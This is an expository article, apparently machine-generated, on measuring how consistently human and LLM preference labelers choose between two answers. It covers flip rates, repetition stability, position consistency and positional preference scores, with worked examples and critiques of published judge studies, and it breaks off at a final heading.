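# Measuring framing sensitivity in preference labelers with flip rates and consistency metrics

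## Preference labelers, frames and three reasons a verdict can change

A preference labeler is a person or a language model that picks the better of two options, most often two chatbots' answers to the same question. A language model in this role is usually called a judge. A labeler may switch from one answer to the other when the two swap places, when the instruction is worded slightly differently, or when someone simply asks again. Flip rates and consistency metrics count how often this happens. Interpreting the count is harder, because a choice can change for different reasons.

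### What labelers do and who uses their choices

The usual set-up for a language-model judge comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which gave a model a question and two answers and asked it to name the better answer or declare a tie. The study also had people compare answers. Fifty-eight labelers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers to a fixed set of 80 questions. Visitors to a public website, Chatbot Arena, cast about 30,000 more in a month by putting a question to two anonymous models and voting for one.

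On the first turn of those 80 conversations, GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with the human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Figures like these did much to make model judges accepted. However, the 85% excludes ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its choice with the order of the answers. With all ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 66% of votes and the experts agreed with one another on 63%, though chance agreement is also less likely with three possible outcomes. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) point out in *JudgeSense* that a judge can track human opinion well on average and still flip on individual items.

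*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a judge's evaluation as whatever the model generates from the material being judged combined with a context, which is mostly a prompt template. The model therefore receives the two answers and everything around them as a single input, and nothing in the mechanism prevents the surrounding text from affecting its choice. The survey also lists the sets of options a judge may be given: two options, three including a tie, or four including separate ties for "both good" and "both bad". The two-option set is enough for most of the theory.

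Developers put these choices to two main uses. One is training a reward model, a function r that assigns each response a number, which then serves as the target when a chatbot learns from feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, set out the usual recipe (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each record in the data holds two options and a label, which is (1, 0) if the labeler preferred x, (0, 1) if the labeler preferred y, and (0.5, 0.5) for no preference. The recipe then assumes that

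P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

and training adjusts r until the labels in the data are as likely as possible under this formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues work with stretches of behavior in a simulated task, where r(x) is a sum of rewards along the way; for a single chatbot response it is one number. The formula has no term for the order of the options or the wording of the question. If a labeler picked x because x came first, the fit can only credit the choice to x.

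The other use is ranking models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts, a judge compares each candidate model's answer with one reference model's answer, and the candidate's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Ayyagari (2026) observes in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that practitioners take such scores at face value and report a 1.2-point improvement as a finding. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Judges Matters* that judges also select the preference data used to train other models. A fault in the labeler can therefore affect a model in more than one way.

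### Verdicts, choice probabilities and frames

A verdict is one answer by a labeler to one comparison. The record of a verdict must name the option the labeler chose, not its position. Suppose a judge answers "A" when x is in slot A, and answers "A" again after x and y trade slots. The judge has chosen the same position twice, but it preferred x the first time and y the second. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) follows the same rule, counting a flip when a swap changes which response the judge prefers. For the four judges in that study, the verdict in the original order matched the reference verdict on 60–69% of the pairs that did not flip and on only 47–51% of those that did. The second range is close to chance, though the pairs that flipped may also be harder.

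Measuring flips requires a separate rule for ties. Ayyagari counts any change in the verdict as a flip, so a move from a win to a tie counts as much as a full reversal. A study that counts only reversals will report a lower rate from the same data.

The choice probability is the chance that a particular labeler picks option x from a particular pair in a given frame, meaning a particular way of presenting the pair. Each verdict is a single draw with that probability, so it reveals very little about the probability's value. For example, labelers with choice probabilities of 0.7 and 0.99 will both most likely pick x. With two frames there are two choice probabilities, p1 and p2.

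For a language model, choice probability has to mean the probability of the final verdict, which can differ from the probability that the model's answer begins with "A" or "B". The second probability is available before the model writes anything, because a model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one). In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three judges from the Qwen3 family did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Taking a verdict from the first-token probabilities on such pairs tends to return whichever response came first. On the 924 pairs where a judge did not begin with a verdict, this forced verdict flipped with the order of the responses 89.7% of the time, against 47.5% for the verdict the judge reached after writing. Two other models, however, began with a verdict on more than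 97% of pairs.

A frame is a feature of the presentation, such as order or wording, that should not bear on which option is better. Anyone who reports a flip rate needs to justify treating the feature they varied as a frame. The order of two independent answers qualifies because each answer was complete before anyone decided which to print first, and swapping them changes no words in either. But if one answer reads "as above, but shorter", its meaning depends on the order, and a change of verdict after a swap may be reasonable.

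*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had language models decide legal disputes. The winner changed with the order of the parties' arguments in between 11% and 58% of trials, depending on the model. These flips count as a defect only if the order is legally non-significant, as the paper describes it. That legal premise seems safe when the two sides argue independently, but less safe when one side is replying to the other.

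In economics, Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, describe a choice problem as a set A of alternatives paired with a frame f. The frame is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but affects the choice anyway, such as the order of names on a ballot. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call much the same thing an ancillary condition. To identify one, they suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else chose on the person's behalf, which is true of a car's color but not of the moment of choosing. They concede that analysts may disagree about which features count as ancillary conditions. A later paper, *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, disputes part of this account and argues that frames do matter for a person's welfare.

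### Chance, the frame, or another question

Suppose a labeler picked x yesterday and picks y today, and the presentation has changed in between. The verdict may have changed for any of three reasons.

A verdict may change by chance. A person's attention wanders, and they might choose either response when a pair is close. Language models vary too, even at temperature zero, where a model is supposed to choose the most probable token every time. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on identical input, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. The share of repeat verdicts that disagreed ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Ayyagari suggests some likely causes, such as rounding that depends on how a server batches its requests, but leaves them as hypotheses. Whatever the causes, some flips would have occurred even if the frame had stayed the same.

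A verdict may change because of the frame, meaning that the labeler's choice probability differs between the two presentations. This is called frame dependence. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from Vicuna-13B, an open model of the time. GPT-4 judged the GPT-3.5 answer more detailed and superior when it came first, but preferred Vicuna's when the order was swapped. This looks like an order effect, but one verdict in each order cannot rule out that GPT-4 is inconsistent on this pair whatever the order. The study of legal disputes faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. It attributes some of its reversals to a consistent lean towards one position and others to instability.

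A verdict can also change because the new wording asks a different question. The labeler has then done nothing wrong, and counting the change as a flip treats an error in the experiment as the labeler's error. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark after review, partly because one of its fact-checking instructions reversed the meaning of the answers, which raised the measured disagreement of every judge. In the current version, one instruction in a typical pair asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other asks whether it is "accurate", with the same two answers available. They call the equivalence of the two questions a construct assumption, and the term is right because counting verdicts cannot establish that equivalence.

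Few rewordings preserve the meaning exactly. "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer is more helpful?" can call for different verdicts when the user has asked for something dangerous, though they otherwise look interchangeable. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) separates the rewordings it certifies as equivalent from those that are only near-equivalent. Its judges apply a written safety policy to single items instead of comparing two options, but the problem is the same. Moving a policy's exceptions from the individual clauses to a section at the front, without changing the content, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond what the judge's own jitter would produce.

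Rewording also affects people, and the line is no easier to draw for them. In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question they asked human labelers. The preferences shifted, though the shift was significant for only some versions of the question. They wanted to steer people towards a particular criterion, such as the total reward along a path rather than the quality of the decisions on it, and they hold that people's underlying goals stayed the same. Even so, a question that directs attention to a different criterion is arguably a different question, and it would be odd to call the resulting change an inconsistency in the labeler.

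### Three labelers with the same flip rate

Swapping two independent answers leaves the question alone, so for a swap only chance and the frame remain. That is already enough to make trouble. The order flip rate is the share of comparisons on which the option chosen changes when the two options swap places (one minus this rate is position consistency). Let p1 be the probability that the labeler picks x when x comes first, and p2 the probability that it picks x when x comes second. If the two verdicts are independent draws, a flip happens in two ways: x wins when it is first and loses when it is second, or the reverse. Hence

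order flip rate = p1 × (1 − p2) + (1 − p1) × p2

This example uses three imaginary labelers. For N and F, x is the option the labeler leans towards, and the probabilities are the same on every pair.

Labeler N (for noise) picks x with probability 0.7 whether x is first or second. Labeler F (for frame) favors x in both orders, picking it with probability 0.9 when x is first and 0.6 when x is second. Labeler D (for deterministic) always gives the same answer when the identical comparison is repeated. On 42% of pairs it picks whichever option is first, and on the other 58% it picks the same option in both orders.

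| Labeler | Calculation | Order flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 + 0.21 | 42% |
| F | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.36 + 0.06 | 42% |
| D | 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0 | 42% |

Chance causes all of N's flips, and the order causes all of D's. F has flips of both kinds, and an individual flip doesn't show which kind it is.

The number is plausible. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families of older open-weight models compare the same 1,164 pairs of responses in both orders. The Qwen judge changed its choice of winner with the order on 42.1% of the pairs. They conclude that this rate alone cannot distinguish ordinary noise from a mild position bias.

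The effect of presentation order on the fitted reward depends on the labeler. Suppose a developer collects many verdicts on one pair, always with x first, and fits the reward formula above. Labeler N yields a reward gap between x and y of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and would yield the same gap with x second. Labeler F yields ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, with x first, but only ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, with x second. Collecting more verdicts in the same order would only estimate the wrong gap more precisely. On pairs where D follows position, the first option always wins, so the fitted gap grows as far as the training setup allows.

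A similar problem affects rankings. In Ayyagari's main experiment, the reference answer always came first and the candidate second. If a judge like F favored a candidate, it would give that candidate 60% of the wins in that order and 90% if the candidate came first. A judge like N would give the candidate 70% in either order.

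## Repetition stability: does the labeler agree with itself?

The simplest test of a labeler is to repeat a question with the same options, order, and instruction. Because the framing hasn't changed, any change in the verdict is chance variation. Researchers summarize these repeats in several ways, and they use the term "flip rate" for two different quantities.

### Four numbers from the same repeats

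Suppose a labeler judges one comparison n times in an identical frame. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, count how many of the n verdicts agree with the most frequent one, and average that share over all comparisons:

repetition stability = average of (count of the most frequent verdict / n)

A labeler that gives the same label every time scores 1. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies the same idea to judges that rate one response at a time, by comparing individual ratings with the most common rating across ten samples.

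The minority share is the fraction of verdicts that differ from the most frequent one, and it equals one minus the stability. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, calls this the flip rate. The name is unfortunate because "flip" suggests a difference between two verdicts, while the minority share compares each verdict with the most frequent one.

The repeat flip rate does compare two verdicts: it is the share of comparisons on which two runs in the same frame differ. A labeler that picks x with probability p will pick x and then y with probability p(1 − p), and y and then x with the same probability. Hence

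repeat flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

If the labeler can also declare a tie, the rate at which two runs disagree is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the three outcomes. Ayyagari estimates this rate by comparing every pair of runs and taking the share of pairs that disagree. Ten runs make 45 pairs.

Yagubyan also reports entropy, the sum of −p × log2(p) over the possible outcomes. It is 0 bits for a labeler that never varies, 1 bit for two equally likely outcomes and about 1.58 bits for three. Entropy is useful when ties are possible. Verdicts that split 60/40/0 and 60/20/20 both have a minority share of 40%, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits. The repeat flip rate also separates them, at 48% and 56%.

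For two outcomes, the numbers compare as follows.

| Probability of the favored option | Minority share | Repeat flip rate | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 9.5% | 0.29 |
| 0.864 | 13.6% | 23.5% | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 42% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Two verdicts can differ only if at least one of them departs from the most frequent verdict, so the repeat flip rate is at most twice the minority share. It is also never smaller than the minority share, and for a steady labeler it is close to double. Two studies could therefore report "flip rates" of 5% and 9.5% for the same behavior if the first used the minority share and the second used the repeat flip rate.

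### What a coin scores in three trials

A fair coin has no preference, so its repetition stability ought to be 0.5. With few trials it comes out higher, because whichever side happens to land more often becomes the standard of agreement. Three tosses give three of a kind with probability 1/4, which scores 1, and a two-to-one split with probability 3/4, which scores 2/3:

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75

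With three equally likely options, all three verdicts agree with probability 1/9, exactly two agree with probability 6/9, and all differ with probability 2/9. The expected score is 1/9 × 1 + 6/9 × 2/3 + 2/9 × 1/3, or about 0.63. This floor falls slowly as the number of trials increases.

| Trials per comparison | Random choice between two options | Random choice among three options |
|---|---|---|
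| 3 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The minority share has the same bias in the other direction, and entropy also comes out too low in small samples. The repeat flip rate avoids this bias if the analyst computes it from pairs of runs. For example, three tosses of a fair coin all match with probability 1/4, which gives no disagreeing pairs. Otherwise, two of the three pairs disagree. The average flip rate is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5, which is the true probability that two tosses differ.

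This arithmetic can also convert published stability scores into repeat flip rates. With three trials and two options, each split comparison has a stability of 2/3, which is 1/3 below the maximum, and a disagreement rate between runs of 2/3. The repeat flip rate is therefore exactly 2 × (1 − repetition stability). With three options, it is between 1.5 and 2 times (1 − repetition stability).

Shi and colleagues ran three trials per comparison, at temperature 1, with 15 judges on two benchmarks. They report that capable judges generally scored above 0.85 and conclude that the position bias of these judges is not random variation. But a score of 0.85 still allows a lot of inconsistency, since with two options it means that two runs disagree on 30% of comparisons. A judge that chose at random on half of all pairs and always gave the same answer on the other half would score 0.875.

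The conclusion has better support for the strongest judges. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B scored between 0.95 and 0.99, so two runs of the same judge disagreed on at most about 10% of comparisons. Even a perfect score would not rule out bias, since a judge that always picks the first option is perfectly stable when the order is fixed.

Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, had a stability of 0.75 on MT-Bench, the set of 80 questions from Zheng and colleagues. Choosing between two options at random would give the same expected score, but the match may be a coincidence. A quarter of the model's calls failed, for instance because the output was in the wrong format, and failed calls seem to count against stability. In four entries of the results, stability equals exactly one minus the share of failed calls. One of these entries is 0.04, but three valid verdicts can't give a stability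 below one third, because at least one of them always matches the most frequent verdict. The 0.75 may therefore reflect bad formatting more than inconsistent verdicts.

On DevBench, a benchmark of software-design tasks, the same judge scored 0.79 with no failed calls reported. With two options, a labeler that picks its favored one 70% of the time would get the same score. However, if the printed spread of ±0.36 is a standard deviation, it is wider than valid verdicts allow, so failed calls may have affected this figure too. The right floor is also unclear, because the main text of *Judging the Judges* gives the judges two options on MT-Bench and three on DevBench, while an appendix reverses these numbers.

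Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from similar data. They ran three open-weight judges three times each on MT-Bench comparisons, with ties allowed, and measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the verdicts were shuffled among the comparisons. It is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance. Llama 3.1 scored 0.265, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.507, and Qwen 3 scored 0.563, all below the customary threshold of 0.8.

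Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of comparisons. If nearly all the rest split two to one, its repetition stability was about 0.87, and two of its runs disagreed on about 26% of comparisons on average. Qwen 3 would probably have exceeded the 0.85 threshold, even though Haldar and Hockenmaier call judges "extremely volatile" on this task.

There is a good reason to correct for chance. If one label accounts for 95% of verdicts, two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. But the correction makes judges harder to compare, because alpha also depends on how the verdicts are distributed. At a repeat flip rate of 5%, alpha is 0.90 if each of two models wins half the comparisons, but 0.47 if one model wins 95% of them. Alpha is therefore hard to interpret without the raw flip rate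 and the distribution of verdicts.

### Fifty repeats per question

Three trials give little information about any single comparison. Yagubyan ran 50 per comparison, using 29 questions from ten categories. Each question had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen to be close in quality. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged the pairs at temperature 1 and could declare a tie.

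The average minority share was 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other (13.6% overall). The medians were only 4% and 6%, because the instability was concentrated in a few questions. For each judge, the minority share exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Verdicts on ordinary pairs may well be more stable, since the answers in these pairs were deliberately close in quality. When the judges scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 or 0.36 points.

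The 13.6% is the chance that a single verdict differs from the most frequent verdict on the same question. Yagubyan takes it to mean that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a re-run, but the per-question results imply that two runs disagree about 18% of the time. This is less than the 23.5% in the table above, which would apply only if every question had the same choice probability. Questions that always get the same verdict add nothing to either average, and the two measures are nearly equal when verdicts are almost evenly split, so variation between questions brings the averages closer together.

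On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent verdict was a tie, at 44%, which gave it a minority share of 56%. Yagubyan describes this as worse than a 50/50 split, but the judge had three possible outcomes, and choosing among them at random would give a minority share of 67%.

The order of the answers raises a more serious doubt. Yagubyan defines consistency for a fixed order but describes an experiment that randomized the order from trial to trial. If the order did vary and the counts record which answer was chosen, not its position, the 13.6% includes any order effect. A judge with no chance variation could then have a minority share of 13.6% over 50 trials if it always picked whichever answer came first on only about 30% of pairs, because the random order would make its choices on those pairs look like coin tosses.

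Yagubyan's description does not make clear whether the order of the answers was fixed. It uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer, which are the same only if the order never changed. A fixed order would mean that order effects did not contribute to the 13.6%, but it would undermine another result. GPT-4o-mini favored A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan reports as a position bias. With a fixed order, the model could equally have been favoring its own answers, as Yagubyan concedes, or A could have been better more often.

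To find how many votes a stable majority requires, Yagubyan also drew random subsets of the 50 trials and measured how often their majority verdict matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time, three votes matched about 90% of the time, and 11 votes were needed to reach 95%.

The 11 is an average over very different questions. On a question with a choice probability of 0.864, three votes give the right majority 95% of the time. With a probability of 0.54, reaching the same confidence takes more than 400 votes, and a full set of 50 will often give the wrong majority. In Yagubyan's own breakdown, three votes were likewise enough for 95% on the stable questions, while 50 were too few on the unstable ones. For a nearly even pair, reporting that the judge has no clear preference seems more sensible than collecting more votes.

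A smaller test compared two instruction templates on ten of the questions, with 20 trials per template for each judge. The most frequent verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, which Yagubyan attributes to wording. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because a judge with a choice probability of 0.54 would change its majority verdict between two batches of 20 almost half the time even under the same template, and Yagubyan notes that the instability rose mainly on questions that were already borderline. The templates also differed in procedure, although they called for the same decision, since one told the judge to think step by step and the other asked for a bare label.

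### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Switching off random sampling reduces chance variation but doesn't eliminate it. When Yagubyan repeated each comparison ten times at temperature 0, the average minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Using fewer trials lowers the minority share slightly by itself, but if the answers were coin tosses, it would fall only from 44% to 38%, so the number of trials doesn't explain most of the drop. GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent answers on 7 of the 29 questions.

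Always taking the top-scoring token guarantees identical output only if the scores are identical. The scores can vary slightly because computers round after each addition, which makes the total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

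*LLM-42* (2026) explains why this order varies between runs. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size depends on who else is using the service at that moment. The arithmetic routines divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can produce slightly different scores from one run to the next.

Rounding only partly explains why identical requests can produce different outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that an individual routine can return identical results for inputs of a fixed shape. Most servers lack batch invariance, so the output for one request can depend on the other requests in the batch. Willison (2025) quotes an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that names varying server load as the primary reason, and adds that the problem is not confined to graphics processors.

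The differences are usually too small to change which token is most likely. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change can then reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. A judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict encounters many of these near-ties.

Engineers can fix this with batch-invariant routines. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt them. But a researcher who gets verdicts from a hosted service may have no say in how the provider runs it.

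Identical output can also hide how close a pair was. A judge that would pick x 55% of the time at temperature 1 might pick x in every run at temperature 0. Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that switching off sampling also hurts accuracy, but their evidence for this is weak. When their three judges decided whether summaries were faithful to the source article, accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average single run, which is no more than the usual spread between runs. They have stronger evidence for taking a majority of three sampled runs, which raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

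### Ten reruns at temperature 0

Ayyagari's experiments give the most detailed measurements of how much a judge still disagrees with itself at temperature 0. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two smaller Gemini models' answers to 50 Arena-Hard prompts, judging each pair ten times with the answers in the same order. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.4% of comparisons. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten, two runs disagreed 32.2% of the time.

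The full experiment compared ten candidate models with a fixed reference on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark with 805 prompts. Gemini's repeat flip rate was 4.94% on Arena-Hard and 5.29% on AlpacaEval 2. Both rates are far below Yagubyan's comparable figure, which is 18% rather than 13.6%, but Yagubyan's judges were sampling at temperature 1. At temperature 0, Yagubyan's minority shares correspond to repeat flip rates of up to about 6% and 16%.

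Ayyagari splits the repeat flip rate into two factors. The waver fraction is the share of comparisons on which the judge changed its verdict at least once in ten runs. The conditional intensity is the repeat flip rate on those comparisons alone. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, a waver fraction of 12.5% times a conditional intensity of 39.6% gives the overall rate of 4.9%. The intensity was between 34% and 40% for all four judges, so the large differences between their overall rates come almost entirely from the waver fraction.

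Both factors depend on the number of runs. If one of ten runs differs from the rest, 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, or 20%. If the runs split evenly, 25 pairs disagree, or 56%. With two outcomes, every wavering comparison falls within that range. Ties raise the maximum, since a 4-3-3 split among three outcomes makes 33 pairs disagree, or 73%, but Ayyagari found that most wavering was between two outcomes. A labeler with a choice probability of 0.95 will waver on 14% of comparisons in three runs and on 40% in ten, so waver fractions from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

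Ayyagari treats stability as a property of the judge, but the results only partly support this. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a repeat flip rate of 0.13% on Arena-Hard in the full experiment, the lowest of any judge. In a second pilot, on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, the same model's rate was 2.9%, about twenty times as high. The pilot compared answers from two closely related models, whereas the full experiment used a reference from an early version of GPT-4 and also changed how the judge returned its verdict. Whichever change mattered more, the repeat flip rate seems to depend on the answer pairs and the procedure as well as the judge.

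The procedure can distort the rate in other ways. The provider may have answered some repeats from a cache instead of generating a new answer. Ayyagari did not prevent this and so regards the rates as lower bounds. Differences in caching could also explain part of the gap between judges. In the second pilot, about 24% of Gemini's calls produced no readable verdict until Ayyagari forced the judge to answer in a fixed data format.

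That pilot also ran every comparison in both orders. Haiku's repeat flip rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, which Ayyagari takes as evidence that the instability doesn't depend on position. But equal rates don't rule out an order effect. A judge that picks x with probability 0.9 when x is first and 0.1 when x is second has a repeat flip rate of 18% in both orders. The same model also won overall in both orders, which is better evidence, though Ayyagari grants that one model was clearly stronger, which could have masked an order effect.

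Much of the variation averages out when a benchmark combines hundreds of verdicts. Gemini picked the same top five models in all ten runs, although two models further down changed places in four of the ten runs on AlpacaEval 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. The choice of prompts mattered more than either judge's run-to-run variation. On Arena-Hard, Ayyagari could not statistically separate six of the nine pairs of neighboring models in Gemini's ranking, and removing Gemini's run-to-run variation from the calculation did not change that number.

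## Swapping the order of the options: position consistency and positional preference scores

Researchers test for order effects by showing each pair twice and swapping the options the second time, because repeating the same order cannot reveal the effect. Position consistency measures how often the same option wins both times. A positional preference score measures whether the labeler leans towards the option shown first or last.

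### Position consistency and the rule for ties

The order flip rate is one minus position consistency. Its other names include conflict rate, used by Gu and colleagues, and swap error, used in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers. The rule for ties can change the rate considerably.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of options in both orders and may declare ties. It picks the same winner in both orders on 60 pairs and declares a tie in both orders on another 10. On 12 pairs, it picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other. On the remaining 18, the winner changes when the order is swapped.

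| Rule | Order flip rate |
|---|---|
| Count any change of verdict | 30/100 = 30% |
| Count only a change of winner | 18/100 = 18% |
| Leave out every pair with a tie in either order | 18/78 = 23% |

*LLMAdBench* applies the strictest rule, which requires a stable judge to keep a tie as a tie after the swap. Its eight judges had an average order flip rate of 31.4%, and the lowest was 24.4%. Some of those flips may be small, such as a narrow win that became a tie.

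Allowing ties can also raise consistency. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical. Without a tie option, the judges would have had to favor a position or pick at random.

Users of the verdicts must also decide how to treat a pair that flipped. One option is to count it as a tie. Zheng and colleagues also mention the bolder option of assigning the order at random and relying on a large sample to average out its effect. Counting flips as ties would turn 42% of labeler N's pairs into ties, even though the order has no effect on N. With a random order, labeler F would pick x 75% of the time, halfway between its 90% when x is first and its 60% when x is second.

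### How much inconsistency chance can produce

If ties are impossible and the two verdicts are independent draws, then

position consistency = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

For a labeler that ignores the order, p1 and p2 are the same number p, and the formula becomes p² + (1 − p)². Labeler N, with p = 0.7, scores 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so a score below 1 doesn't prove an order effect. A labeler that ignores the order and picks its favored option 90% of the time scores 0.82, the same as GPT-4 on MT-Bench in the study by Shi and colleagues. Chance probably doesn't explain GPT-4's whole score, though, because its repeated verdicts were steadier than p = 0.9 would imply. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports a related classification test in which four of ten models did not flip significantly more often when the label order was reversed than when the same prompt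 was run twice.

A very low score is more informative. Rearranging the formula gives

position consistency = 1/2 + 2 × (p1 − 1/2) × (p2 − 1/2)

If p1 and p2 are equal, the product is a square and cannot be negative, so a labeler that ignores the order has an expected consistency of at least 0.5, however noisy it is. A score clearly below 0.5 on a large set of pairs means that, for some pairs, the labeler favors x in one order and y in the other. If the labeler can declare ties, the 0.5 minimum drops to one third.

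Two of Shi and colleagues' judges fall below even the lower floor. On DevBench, the set of software-design tasks, Claude-3-Haiku had a consistency of 0.23 and Llama-4-Scout had 0.12, and chance cannot plausibly explain either score. Gemma-3n-E4B scored 0.41 on the same tasks, which would point to an order effect if the judge had only two options, but not necessarily if it could also declare a tie. The study is inconsistent about which benchmark allowed ties, so the 0.41 alone doesn't establish an order effect.

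An order effect doesn't always push consistency below the floor. Labeler F's choices depend on the order, but it favors x in both orders, so its consistency is 0.58, the same as N's.

### Which way the flips go

A flip can take two forms when ties are impossible. In a primacy flip, the option shown first wins both times, and in a recency flip, the option shown last does. Subtracting one count from the other gives a positional preference score for n comparisons:

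positional preference score = (recency flips − primacy flips) / n

The positional preference score runs from −1, when the first option always wins, to 1, when the last option always wins. Its absolute value cannot exceed the order flip rate, and equals that rate only if every flip favors the same position.

Other studies report |P(first) − 0.5|, where P(first) is the share of all verdicts, over both orders, that go to the option shown first. Each primacy flip contributes two such verdicts, each recency flip contributes none, and each consistent pair contributes one. Out of 2n verdicts, the first option therefore wins n + primacy flips − recency flips. Dividing by 2n gives

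P(first) = 1/2 − (positional preference score) / 2

The positional preference score is therefore twice as far from zero as P(first) is from 0.5. The numbers for the three imaginary labelers follow.

| Labeler | Position consistency | Primacy flips | Recency flips | Positional preference score | P(first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.58 | 21% | 21% | 0 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.58 | 36% | 6% | −0.30 | 0.65 |
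| D | 0.58 | 42% | 0% | −0.42 | 0.71 |

The positional preference score distinguishes three labelers that position consistency could not tell apart. Its expected value on any pair is p2 − p1, which for F is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.30. N's chance flips cancel out on average because each is equally likely to go in either direction.

The software guide *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* describes a significance test that compares the numbers of primacy and recency flips. If the labeler ignores the order, each flip is equally likely to be either kind, and the test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then be. An uneven split is therefore evidence of an order effect, even without repeats. An even split is much less informative, and the guide warns against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no preference.

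In an early measurement of these flips in 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent | Favored first | Favored last | Positional preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | −0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | −0.49 |
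| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | −0.75 |

GPT-4's percentages correspond to 24 primacy flips and 4 recency flips. In 28 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 10,000 attempts. Together, the flips leave little doubt that GPT-4 depended on the order, although no individual flip shows this. However, the pairs were unusually hard, and all three models are long out of date.

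The judges in this experiment saw the answers under the names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and swapping the answers left the names in place. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 favored the first answer on only 11.2% of pairs and the last on 28.7%. Its score went from −0.75 to about +0.18, while GPT-4's barely changed. Much of Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first position had been a preference for the name "Assistant A".

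P(first) measures positional preference only if both orders are equally common. Otherwise, the better option may come first more often. Yagubyan may have used a fixed order, which could explain why he found significant position bias for both judges on 24 of the 29 questions.

Having more verdicts in one order than the other also causes problems when researchers combine several judges. *DIAL* (2026) corrects a panel's verdicts for position effects and uses some human verdicts to calibrate them. One of its tests kept every verdict in the original order but only 5% of the swapped copies. Methods that ignored order got worse as the imbalance grew, while the method that modeled order remained stable.

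### What the preference fairness formula measures

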